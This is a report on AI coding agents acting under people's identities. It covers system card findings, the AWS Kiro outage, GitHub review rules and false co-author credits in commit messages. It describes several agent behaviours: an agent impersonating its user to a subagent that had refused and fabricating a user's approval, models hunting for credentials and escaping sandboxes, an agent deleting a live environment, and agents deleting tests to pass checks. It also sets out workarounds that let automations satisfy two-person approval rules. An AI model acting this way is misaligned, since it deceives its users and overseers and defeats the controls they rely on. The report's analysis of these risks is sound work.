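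Claude Fable 5.1 misrepresented its user to another agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a user who had written only "post" about a code review. A subagent, which the model had started to do part of the work, refused to post the review without direct orders from the user. The model then started a new subagent and wrote to it in the first person under the user's name, saying that the user had written the review and wanted it posted under their identity. The user had written none of it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks commands in the user's place, stopped the attempt.

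In another case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A recorded approval is therefore weak evidence when the agent that needed it also recorded it. Anthropic saw this kind of behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but an agent can produce hundreds of responses in one long task, so the share of tasks affected could be considerably higher.

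Anthropic also found a possible cause in its own training, part of which rewards a model for completing tasks on a simulated computer. A small fraction of those tasks began at a login screen, and the model had no password. Models could get past the screen by guessing a common password or, in extreme cases, creating new keys for themselves, and the training rewarded them for it. Anthropic then built a test with login screens in other settings, and all Claude models in production looked for credentials or tried to guess them in every task.

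Anthropic's audit found that about half of its computer-use training environments either rewarded hacks such as getting past logins or left room for them. Anthropic does not connect this finding to the pilot of Opus 4.6, but it would explain the agent's behavior there well, because a model rewarded for getting past logins has learned to treat a missing login as part of the task. Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them, but this does not change the models it had already trained.

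The most recent figures come from a test of whether models stay inside a sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results, which Anthropic published in November. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and in most of them the model could complete the task only by escaping.

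| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% in about five months is the best evidence that developers can train this behavior down. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, where most tasks do not require an agent to break out of anything. They also count credentials together with other files and do not cover Opus 4.6. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

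### Bad behavior or a misplaced token

One reading of the GitHub incident is that the model misbehaved. An employee who knowingly used a colleague's token to avoid asking for a login would have broken the rules at most companies, however easy the token was to find. Anthropic takes this view, writing that the model "acted irresponsibly". Asking would have taken one message, and the requester was evidently available to answer.

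The other reading is that the token should not have been there. Somebody misplaced it on an internal system, where any employee or program with access could have used it. Deleting it would have stopped the agent, whatever the model was inclined to do. Anthropic's engineers argue for limiting what an agent can reach before working on how it behaves, because safeguards based on a model's judgment always miss something. Auto mode, for example, catches about 83% of over-eager actions before they happen.

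Human approval is not a dependable substitute. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests. In the GitHub case, an approver would also have needed to recognize whose token the agent was about to use.

Both readings of the GitHub incident are correct, so the model's developer has to train it to stop and ask, and the company has to find its stray tokens. For a company deciding what to do this week, finding the tokens is the better place to start, because it helps whichever model the staff use.

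Neither reading fits the Slack incident as well. The token belonged to the requester, and staff had meant the agent to have broad access to that computer, so it is harder to argue that the token should not have been there. The model's fault was also smaller. It used its own user's account to ask colleagues a question in the user's name without checking first. With a search tool for the knowledge base, it would have had no reason to use Slack.

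## An agent with an engineer's role: the AWS Cost Explorer outage

If a company lets an agent work with an employee's permissions, the agent can act as that employee without finding a stray token. Staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, described this arrangement to the Financial Times after an outage in December 2025. They said the company's own coding agent caused the outage, but Amazon blamed a misconfigured role.

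### Two accounts of one outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, which retells the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of resources the system ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The sources placed it in mid-December, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives December 15 as an approximate date.

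Amazon responded on February 20 with a post on its own site. It described a brief, "extremely limited" event that affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It said it had received no customer inquiries. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to a statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work.

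The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon accepts that AI tools played a part, though it calls this a coincidence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has offered no alternative to the 13-hour figure. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon did call another claim in the same article "entirely false", so its failure to deny this one gives the four sources some support. Nobody has published a log that would settle the matter.

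### The tool as an extension of its operator

Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval before making the changes, although such approval was Amazon's usual practice.

Amazon's response fits this description. It afterward added safeguards that included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Before that, at least one engineer could evidently reach production without a colleague's review.

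Treating the agent as part of the engineer also affects what counts as a second opinion. If the agent proposes a deletion and the engineer who started the task agrees, only one person has considered it. Under a rule that requires someone else's approval, another engineer would still have to approve the deletion.

### How an AWS role works

An AWS role is an identity in its own right. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a role does not belong to one person and has no permanent password or key. Anyone its settings allow can "assume" the role, or take it on, for a limited session.

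To start a session, an engineer or program sends AWS an AssumeRole request with the role and a session name. AWS checks the role's trust policy, which lists who may assume it, and returns temporary credentials: a key ID, a secret key and a session token. Any person or program with these credentials can do what the role allows until they expire. AWS's sample code requests a one-hour session. Ending a session early requires separate steps, because the role has no password to change.

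CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records different identities for an AssumeRole request and the actions that follow it. When an ordinary AWS user assumes a role, the log in that user's account names the user. For the actions that follow, AWS lists the recorded identity as "Role identity only (no user)". A typical entry contains a role such as DeveloperRole and a session name such as developer-session.

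An investigator who finds a deletion therefore has to trace it back to the request that opened the session. The temporary key's ID can link the two because it appears in the AssumeRole entry and, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, in the details of later actions. If the engineer came from a different AWS account, the engineer's name may appear only in that account's log.

This search identifies whoever opened the session, but an agent may be using a session that someone else opened. In security guidance from April 2026, AWS warns that developers often let coding assistants use the credentials already on their machines, including personal administrator credentials, shared roles or even production roles. The agent then signs its requests with the same temporary key as the engineer, under the same session name, and usually from the same network address. Nobody has published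 how Kiro got its access in December, but this route would match the employees' description.

### Fields that can tell them apart

CloudTrail has several fields that could separate the engineer from the agent, but most of them depend on someone having set them beforehand.

| Field | Who sets it | What it contains if the agent borrows the engineer's open session |
|---|---|---|
| Session name | Whoever assumes the role | The name the engineer's session already had |
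| Source identity | Whoever assumes the role, within limits an administrator can set | The engineer's value, if there is one |
| Session tags | Whoever assumes the role | The engineer's tags, if there are any |
| User agent | The program that sends the request | The agent's marker, if its maker added one |
| Marker for AWS-managed agent servers | AWS | The server's name, but only if the agent goes through that server |

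Source identity is a short piece of text that identifies the person or application behind a session. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change it during the session, and it carries over when someone uses one role to assume another. AWS does not control the value, so an administrator who wants to rely on it has to restrict it, for instance by letting each user enter only their own user name.

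These rules let a company record both names. An engineer's session can start with the engineer's name as its source identity. A program that launches the agent can then use that session to assume a narrower role, with the agent's name as the new session name. Later log entries would contain the engineer's name in one field and the agent's in the other, which comes close to delegation. The arrangement fails if the agent can still access the engineer's original credentials.

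The user agent is a line of text in which a program identifies itself. In September 2025, about three months before the outage, AWS (2025) explained that its coding assistant Amazon Q Developer adds identifiers to this line when it runs AWS commands. Customers could use these identifiers to find the commands in CloudTrail and to write rules that let the assistant read data but not change it. AWS could therefore already mark the work of one of its agents, but it is not publicly known whether Kiro sent a similar marker in December. Because the calling program writes the line, the marker is reliable only if that program is unmodified and identifies itself accurately.

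AWS offers a stronger marker for agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol servers it runs. In March 2026, AWS announced that these servers attach two labels to every request they pass on. A rule can check for the labels, so an engineer could delete a file directly while AWS refuses the same deletion when an agent requests it through one of these servers. The caller cannot forge the labels because AWS adds them. If the customer has turned on logging for this type of event, the log contains the server's name in three fields. A separate type of entry can contain an exact copy of the agent's request to the server. AWS presents the labels as something customers asked for and does not mention the Cost Explorer outage.

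An agent can avoid all of this by running a shell command, which Kiro and Claude Code can both do. The command goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and without the labels. In its April guidance, AWS acknowledges this gap and recommends limiting the role's permissions, which apply to both routes. If Kiro deleted the environment with an ordinary command under the engineer's role, even the newer labels would not have appeared in the log.

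### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon is right about permissions. AWS enforces a role's limits regardless of what sends the request, so a faulty script or a careless engineer could have deleted the same environment with the same role. A role without permission to delete it would have stopped them and Kiro. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should not exist without peer review, "AI or not". Amazon also had a much larger outage that did not involve an agent. It lasted 15 hours in October 2025, and the company blamed a bug in its automation software.

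But the comparison with "any developer tool" leaves out who decided to delete the environment. An ordinary script carries out a deletion that a person chose. In the Financial Times account, the engineers asked Kiro to make changes and Kiro chose to delete the environment. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The engineers made a mistake in giving the agent that much access and freedom, but "user error" doesn't cover the agent's separate mistake of choosing to delete a live environment.

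AWS draws the same distinction in its April 2026 guidance to customers, warning that companies designed their existing roles on the assumption that users would behave predictably and exercise judgment. A developer's role may allow the deletion of any stored file because the developer can recognize production data and leave it alone. An agent with that role "operates at machine speed without human judgment" and can make thousands of requests in seconds. This guidance is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim, two months earlier, that the type of tool made no difference.

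Speed is the less certain part of the objection in this case. The interruption lasted 13 hours, but nobody has reported how quickly Kiro carried out the deletion or whether anyone was watching. Outsiders also can't know whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen differently. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test environment, and people also mistakenly do it in production.

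Amazon also told the Financial Times it had no evidence that AI tools make mistakes more often, but it published no figures. To compare error rates, the company would need records that separate agents' actions from engineers' actions. If its agents worked in engineers' sessions without a marker, CloudTrail alone could not provide those records.

Amazon's other defense was that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. But according to Kiro's documentation page *Autopilot*, the agent can edit files, run commands and make architectural decisions without approval at each step in Autopilot mode, which is the default. Kiro's *Privacy and security* page adds that commands the agent does not recognize need the user's approval in every mode. These pages may describe a later version than the one the engineers used.

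Amazon blamed the failure of this safeguard on the engineer's broad permissions, but Kiro's approval prompts are a separate control that a wider role does not switch off. Either the engineer approved the deletion, the engineer had told Kiro not to ask, or the prompt did not cover that action. Amazon has not said which. An engineer who read and approved the deletion bears much more responsibility for it than one who never saw it.

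### The second incident and the changes at Amazon

The Financial Times reported that an AI tool was behind at least one other recent outage, which TechTarget links to Amazon Q. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Yet its comment to the newspaper referred to "both instances", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*) that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is therefore about which part of the company the second event affected. Amazon has published nothing about whose permissions the tool used.

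Some reports also connected AWS with outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. Amazon denies any connection and says that only one of those incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A log naming the engineer would have been accurate, because the engineer took the action, but it would not have shown the source of the advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, that promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the store. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

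For the December outage, Amazon mentions "numerous safeguards" but identifies only the mandatory peer review for production access. The wording does not make clear whether a colleague reviews each change, as code review rules usually require, or only the engineer's request for access. Reviewing access alone could catch a role that was too broad, but it would not stop an approved engineer from handing the session to an agent, which could then choose an action the reviewer had never considered.

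The April guidance from AWS goes further and recommends separate, narrower roles for agents, each with a permission boundary that limits its access even if someone grants it too much by mistake. This would address the fault Amazon blamed for the outage, and the separate role would make the agent's actions easier to find in the log. The guidance is advice for customers, and Amazon has not said whether its own engineers now follow it.

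## Bot accounts, repository roles and the second reviewer on GitHub

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. Teams on GitHub can similarly require someone other than the author to approve a code change before anyone can merge it. GitHub applies this rule by comparing accounts. An agent with its own account leaves more accurate records than one with a borrowed token, but the separate account changes who counts as the author, and therefore who may approve.

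### What a bot gains as a collaborator

The quickest way to give an agent its own identity is to open an ordinary user account for it, as in Poehnelt's recipe. Someone who controls the repository (a project's files and their history) invites that account. Whoever runs the bot accepts the invitation while logged in as the bot, then creates a token or SSH key for the agent. GitHub then treats the bot like a person newly added to the project. What the bot can do depends on its role and on whether a person or an organization owns the repository.

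A repository owned by a personal account has only an owner and collaborators. According to GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository*, collaborators can push code, merge pull requests and submit reviews that affect whether a pull request can be merged. The owner of a private repository cannot give them read-only access. A developer who invites a bot only to read and comment on private code therefore also lets it change the code and approve other people's changes. Removing the bot later ends its access but does not delete any copies of the code it has downloaded.

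Organizations can choose between five roles. These are the permissions in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* that matter most for an agent:

| Permission | Read | Triage | Write | Maintain | Admin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a pull request from a separate copy of the repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label, close and assign other people's pull requests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
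| Push code to the repository | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give an approval that counts, and merge | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose how pull requests merge | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the approval rules | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An agent needs the Write role to push to the organization's repository, and none of the five roles lets an account push without also letting it approve and merge. Write also lets an account edit and run workflows and replace the secrets they use. An agent with only the Read role can still contribute by pushing to its own copy of the repository (a fork) and opening a pull request from there. It can also review other people's changes, but its approvals don't count toward the number a repository requires.

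A bot may have more access than the role in its invitation gives it. Organization owners can set a base permission for all members, so a bot that joins as a member gets at least that much access to every repository the organization owns. An agent that holds an administrator's token can approve changes and alter the settings that require approval.

### A bot account compared with a GitHub App

A GitHub App gives an organization finer control than a bot account does. The app has separate permissions instead of a role, so it can be limited to reading code, and whoever installs it chooses which repositories it can reach. GitHub recommends apps for long-running integrations. An app's tokens expire sooner than the personal access token a bot account may use. Unlike a bot account, an app does not take up a seat in the organization.

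An app stays installed when the person who set it up leaves. The automation keeps running, but the departure gives nobody a reason to ask whether the organization still needs the app. A bot account also remains after its creator leaves, but someone has to take over its password.

Bot accounts and GitHub Apps also leave different records. When a bot account acts, GitHub shows only that account. When a GitHub App acts for a user who has authorized it, GitHub shows both the app and the user, which is close to delegation. OAuth apps, an older type, can act only for a user, and GitHub does not show that an app was involved.

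An app could still merge changes without any approval if an administrator put it on the list of those allowed to bypass the repository's rules.

### How many people have judged Ana's change

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes how an administrator sets the number of approving reviews that a pull request needs before anyone can merge it into a protected branch, usually the main version of the code. Only approvals from accounts with write access count, and the author of a pull request cannot approve it. Requiring one approval used to amount to a two-person rule, because GitHub checked for two separate accounts and each had a different person behind it.

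Suppose a repository requires one approval, and Ana asks an agent to fix how the program rounds prices. Her colleague Ben works on the same repository.

If the agent opens a pull request with Ana's token, GitHub names Ana as the author. The record is wrong about who wrote the code, but it rightly prevents Ana from approving the change, so Ben has to. Both of them have then reviewed the code if Ana read it before the agent opened the pull request. Otherwise, only Ben has.

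If the agent has its own bot account, the record is accurate. But Ana is no longer the author, so GitHub accepts her approval and lets her merge. She is the only person who has judged the code, and the agent wrote it to her instructions. If she misunderstood how prices should be rounded, the code will match her misunderstanding and look right to her. A second reviewer is also supposed to stop anyone who takes over Ana's account from merging whatever they like, but here they could have the bot write the code and then approve it as Ana.

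If the bot may also approve pull requests, a change could be merged without anyone having read it. GitHub stops the bot from approving a pull request it opened, but the agent could open the pull request with Ana's token and approve it from the bot account. The author and approver would then be different accounts. Two bots, one writing and one approving, would have the same effect.

| How the agent works | Author on GitHub | Approver | People who have judged the code |
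|---|---|---|---|
| With Ana's token | Ana | Ben | Ben, and Ana if she read it |
| With its own bot account | The bot | Ana | Ana |
| With Ana's token to write and the bot account to approve | Ana | The bot | Possibly nobody |

So a company that gives its agent a separate account to fix attribution can let one person do what used to require two, without changing any rule. A borrowed token has its own weakness, since an agent with Ana's token could approve Ben's changes in her name.

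GitHub's optional settings help only a little. An administrator can require an approval from someone other than the last account to push. Ana's approval would then not count if she had just added her own code to the bot's pull request, but she could ask the agent to make the edit instead. Requiring two approvals would make Ben's review necessary again, but changes Ana wrote by hand would then need approvals from two other people, which a two-person team could not supply.

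### A bot that could not approve its own work

A thread on the forum of Cursor, the code editor that PocketOS used, shows GitHub's rule in practice. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user had set up an automation that approved low-risk pull requests and assigned reviewers to riskier ones. It could not approve pull requests that other Cursor automations had opened. Those were the minor documentation updates the user most wanted to approve automatically, and someone still had to approve each one manually.

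According to the reply, this was not a bug in Cursor. All Cursor automations act on GitHub as cursor[bot], and GitHub does not let the same actor open a pull request and approve it. The rule correctly stopped one piece of software from being both author and reviewer, even though the user considered these changes trivial.

The same reply offered two ways around the rule. The user could connect a personal GitHub account, so that pull requests appeared under the user's name and cursor[bot] approved them, or register a separate GitHub App to do the approving. Either would satisfy GitHub without adding a person. The first would also make the record worse, because it would name a human author for a change that an automation had written and that no human might have seen. The reply presented this arrangement, which is the third row of Ana's table, as ordinary setup advice.

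That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a spelling correction in a manual, but the same setup would also work for a change to the login code unless the automation itself flagged the change as risky.

### The requester rule for Copilot

GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, opens pull requests under Copilot's name, so without a special rule, Ana's approval of its work could count as it would for a bot's. According to GitHub's instructions for reviewing Copilot's work, the person who requested the pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so Ben still has to approve it.

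Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author, so the record correctly shows who wrote the code and who asked for it. The requester rule keeps the review independent. Neither Ana's token nor an ordinary bot account provides both an accurate record and an independent review.

Automations needed a different solution because they run on a schedule or in response to an event, so nobody requests each task. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests and code to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve them. This attribution is a little less accurate, since the creator may not know that a particular change exists, but it ensures that there is always someone GitHub can bar from approving the change.

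Barring an automation's creator from approving its changes does not always bar the person who requested them. For example, Ana might set up an automation that tries to fix every new bug report, and Ben might file one. Ben has in effect asked for the change, but GitHub's documentation describes barring only Ana from approving it, so Ben could approve a fix for his own report. By default, GitHub ignores events from people without write access, but this doesn't stop Ben because he has write access.

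Shared conversations make it harder still to identify one requester. In August, GitHub (2026) let teams start Copilot tasks from a discussion in Microsoft Teams, where several people can help shape the work. Administrators can require one additional approval for any pull request attributed to the Teams integration, so a repository that normally needs one approval would need two for these changes but still only one for changes by people. This option requires the agent to have its own identity, because GitHub could not single out the agent's pull requests if they appeared under an employee's name.

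### Why a home-made bot does not get the same treatment

GitHub can apply the requester rule to Copilot because it runs Copilot and receives the request. If Ana asks a home-made bot for a change through chat or a terminal, GitHub never receives the request. When the bot opens its pull request, GitHub receives the bot's token and has no reliable way to connect the bot with Ana. The bot could add a line crediting her as co-author, but the bot itself supplies that text, and GitHub does not use it to decide whose approval counts.

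A team with its own agent therefore has to build the protection itself. One option is a GitHub App that acts on behalf of the requester, Ana. The pull request then belongs to her account, GitHub shows the app's involvement, and Ana cannot approve it. This works only if the agent always uses the token Ana authorized, not the app's own.

Administrators can also require approvals from named teams, under a rule that GitHub made generally available in February 2026 (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). They can name up to 15 teams, each responsible for certain files. Naming a team that contains only people would keep a bot from supplying the required approval, but Ana could still approve her own bot's work unless the approval had to come from a team she did not belong to. Charlie Labs' *Repo safety*, advice from a company that makes a coding agent, suggests requiring approval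 from the security team for login code and from the platform team for infrastructure. The rule is not available for repositories owned by a personal account, which have no teams.

Some organizations write their own check. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls*, a training text, mentions checks that count approvals only from human users. Its sample workflow looks for pull requests whose author is named github-copilot[bot], so a team that built its own bot would have to add that bot's name. The team would also need to control who can report the result. On GitHub, any account with write access, including a bot the check is meant to restrain, can mark any check as passed unless the administrator has named one app as the only accepted source.

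### What GitHub changed in 2026

GitHub originally treated Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot pushed code, no workflow ran until a person with write access clicked a button to approve it. In March, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, administrators gained a setting that lets workflows run without approval. Approval is still required by default.

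The setting does not affect who must approve the merge, but it matters because workflows can have access to tokens and secrets. GitHub advises reviewers to look closely at any changes Copilot makes to workflow files before letting the workflows run. With the setting on, the new code may run before anyone has reviewed it. GitHub acknowledged this risk but offered the setting because waiting for approval slowed testing.

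Copilot also became a more important reviewer. Copilot code review, a separate feature, uses AI models to read and comment on pull requests. It used to provide only a limited review when automatic settings requested one for the cloud agent's own pull requests. In August, GitHub (2026) extended the full review to these pull requests and made automatic reviews available for pull requests by other bots. Those bots had been excluded because they had no Copilot license, so GitHub had no licensed account to attribute the review to. Organizations can now pay for these reviews directly.

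From July 20, turning on the GitHub Code Quality feature also requested a Copilot review of every pull request into the main branch. GitHub reversed this in August after users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice (GitHub, 2026).

Then in September, GitHub let Copilot's approval count toward the number required to merge a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes a public preview in which every Copilot review assesses whether the change is ready. The assessment alone has no effect on merging, but Copilot can also submit an approval if an administrator has turned approvals on. New commits cancel that approval, as they would a person's. Copilot approvals are off by default, an enterprise or organization can forbid them, and repository administrators can restrict them to certain files.

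With this feature on, a repository that requires one approval no longer requires a second person, even for code written by hand, because Copilot could approve what Ana writes. The announcement does not mention whether Copilot may also approve changes written by its own cloud agent. GitHub's earlier documentation rules out approval by the cloud agent, but Copilot code review is a separate feature. If GitHub allows Copilot code review to approve the agent's changes, the requester rule would still exclude Ana's approval, but Copilot's could replace Ben's.

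### Speed and independence

Agents write pull requests faster than people can read them. GitHub's May 2026 guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, reports that Copilot code review had processed more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involved an agent. If every change has to wait for Ben, the agents save Ana time mainly by adding to Ben's work. He may then start approving changes without reading them, so each change still waits for him but only appears to get a second opinion.

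Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's tests of three versions of Copilot's automated review. The two lighter versions took a median of about four minutes per review and cost $0.19 and $1.18. The most thorough, called Max, took 12 minutes and cost $7.90. GitHub estimates that the three versions caught between 57% and 67% of the issues.

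Even Max therefore missed about a third. GitHub counted only the issues that people and other AI reviewers had found, according to its post in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). The true share is probably larger, because bugs that nobody noticed weren't counted. The post gives no matching figure for human reviewers, who also miss bugs, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Ben would do better than Copilot.

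They do support having a reviewer that differs from the author. GitHub's post gives the example of a reviewer with a 60% chance of spotting a certain bug. Two independent attempts would find it 84% of the time, and three would find it 94% of the time. In practice, GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run of the same model, because each model has bugs it rarely catches however many times it runs. At a budget of $3 per review, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs in a benchmark, against 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the bugs it has just written.

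A colleague differs from the agent in ways that another model does not. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese report on GitHub's May guide, lists what the agent lacks, including incident history and operating limits not written down in the repository. The guide also warns that agents sometimes delete or skip tests to get a change through, so a passing test is weaker evidence when the agent could edit it. In the guide, GitHub recommended automated review as a filter before human review, not a replacement for it, but four months later GitHub let administrators use automated review as a replacement.

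Human review has its own problems. GitHub's guide cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code had more redundancy than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. Ben's approval is useful only if he has time to read the code and knows that an agent wrote it. Accurate attribution helps him know who wrote it, which is a good reason not to go back to Ana's token.

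The option to choose which file paths Copilot may approve is the most promising part of the September change, since it lets a team save its reviewers for code where a mistake would be serious. Teams will probably start with documentation, as the Cursor user wanted to. They should choose the paths carefully, because agents' instruction files are often plain text and can sit in the same folders as the manual. A rule that lets Copilot approve all documentation could also let it approve new instructions for agents, including a line like the one that directed the assistant in the GitLab case to a file full of passwords.

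## Commit messages that credited the wrong author

GitHub's Copilot agent lists itself as the author of a commit and the person who requested the work as co-author. Git has no field for a second author, so the co-author's name and email address go in a line at the end of the commit message that starts with "Co-authored-by:". Other agents reverse the roles, listing the developer as author and the agent as co-author. In 2025 and 2026, some of these lines named the wrong person, and others credited Copilot with work it had not done. Many agents' commits had no such line.

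### How GitHub turns the line into a credit

SciVision's *Git commits with coauthor / multiple authors* describes the "Co-authored-by" line as a plain-text convention that GitHub and GitLab have adopted. Git stores it like any other part of the commit message. According to Imperial College London's *Co-authoring git commits* (2025), GitHub matches the email address in the line to an account, as it does for the commit's author. The person or agent that writes the message therefore decides who is credited as a co-author.

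GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* tells authors to ask co-authors which email address they want to use, but the procedure has no step for co-authors to confirm the credit. Crediting an organization with an "on-behalf-of:" line has stricter requirements that don't apply to crediting a person. The author must sign the commit and belong to the organization, and the author's and organization's email addresses must both be in a domain the organization has verified.

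Like a false author field, a false co-author line gives nobody access to the code. It only affects what people believe when they read the history, and they seldom have better evidence of who wrote the code. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code?* (2025) summarizes a study of commits made in other people's names, for which researchers interviewed 17 open-source contributors. Most knew little about the risk until they saw a demonstration. The researchers also found that few developers sign their commits, partly because signing is inconvenient.

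### VS Code credits Copilot

Microsoft added a setting called git.addAICoAuthor to its code editor, VS Code, in version 1.110, released in March 2026. The setting, off by default, adds a line naming Copilot as co-author when AI has contributed to a commit. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that a Microsoft product manager then proposed changing the default from "off" to "all", and that Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team merged the change on April 16. Microsoft did not mention the change in a release note.

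Some of the credits that followed were by design, and others came from a bug. The "all" setting covers any AI interaction, including inline completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types. A developer who wrote hundreds of lines by hand and accepted one suggestion could therefore get Copilot as a co-author by design. The bug credited Copilot when it had not been involved, even for developers who had turned off VS Code's AI features.

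One reported case could belong to either group. A developer discarded Copilot's suggested commit message and wrote one by hand, but the commit history still credited Copilot. If VS Code counted the discarded suggestion as an interaction, the setting worked as designed, but the credit was still misleading.

VS Code added the line after developers had finished the message, and the message editor never displayed it. Developers found out only if they looked at the history afterward.

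Vasyura apologized on the discussion site Hacker News for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation". Vasyura denied any ill intent and explained that some customers expect the feature and that similar tools have it. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* adds that Vasyura attributed the reversal to the bug, not the backlash, and that testing had caught the bug before Microsoft shipped it. That would mean Microsoft shipped a known bug, which is a different problem from testing too little. Windows Central quotes the apology but only paraphrases the comment about testing, so the apology is the more reliable source.

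The most serious objection came from a user who never wanted such lines and feared appearing to use an AI tool the employer had not approved, which the user wrote "could cost people their jobs". A developer might have disabled the AI features to follow an employer's rule, and the commit would then look like an admission of breaking it. Other critics did not believe that Microsoft had enabled the line by accident, since it had been adding Copilot to so many of its products.

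Microsoft set the default back to "off" and corrected the faulty detection, and It's FOSS expected both changes in version 1.119. There may have been another change, since Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent or Human?*, a study of agents' commits, that the default changed in three consecutive releases. To interpret a Copilot line from that spring, a reader would need the developer's VS Code version and settings, and an ordinary commit contains neither.

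The fix did not correct existing commits. A project at 3GPP, the mobile telephony standards body, opened a task titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to remove a false Copilot line from a single commit. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, which include the message and the previous commit's identifier. Correcting an old message therefore changes the identifier of every later commit, and everyone with a copy of the project has to switch to the new history. Many projects will probably leave the false credit in place.

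### A colleague's name copied from earlier commits

Cursor's cloud agents, which run on Cursor's servers, add the requester as co-author. Cursor passes the name of the person who started the task to a hook, a small script that Git runs whenever the agent commits. The bug ypark reported on Cursor's forum, in *Cloud Agent co-author hook can be preempted by AI-hallucinated Co-authored-by trailer*, arose because the agent could write a co-author line before the hook did.

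Suppose Ana starts a task in a repository where most of the agent's earlier commits credit Ben, who uses the agent most. The agent copies the pattern from the history and ends its commit message with a co-author line naming Ben. The hook finds that the message already has a co-author line and stops without adding Ana. The commit credits Ben for a task he may never have heard of, and the next agent has one more example to copy.

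A Cursor employee confirmed the bug and sent it to the engineering team. Another user later reported the same problem and asked for an update.

Nobody's credential was misused here, unlike in Anthropic's pilot, where an agent opened a pull request with a colleague's token. Cursor had the right name throughout, but its hook accepted a co-author line that a language model had written by imitation. GitHub accepts several co-author lines, so the hook could always add Ana's, but Ben's would remain. Deleting every co-author line the agent wrote would remove Ben's but could also remove a real co-author whom Ana had asked the agent to credit. A reasonable compromise would be to put the requester in a separate line that only the hook may write, and to reject any copy of that line from the agent.

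### An email address that led to a stranger

Claude Code credits itself with a co-author line that contains an Anthropic no-reply address. *The New Git Blame*, a post by Alissa V. for the software company PullFlow, reports that Anthropic had not at first registered this address on GitHub and an unrelated user had claimed it, so GitHub showed that user beside Claude's commits in some public projects. The post names the user but does not link to an affected project. It is still credible, because GitHub's matching by email would produce this result.

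*Misattributed authorship in commit log here on Github*, a discussion among Bitcoin developers, describes an earlier case in which a participant managed to appear as the author of other people's commits. The participant reported the problem to GitHub and saw it disappear, but later did it again the same way. In April 2017 another developer believed that GitHub had solved the problem by assigning all commits with invalid email addresses to a placeholder account. That would probably not have helped Anthropic, because its address was a normal one that it had not yet claimed.

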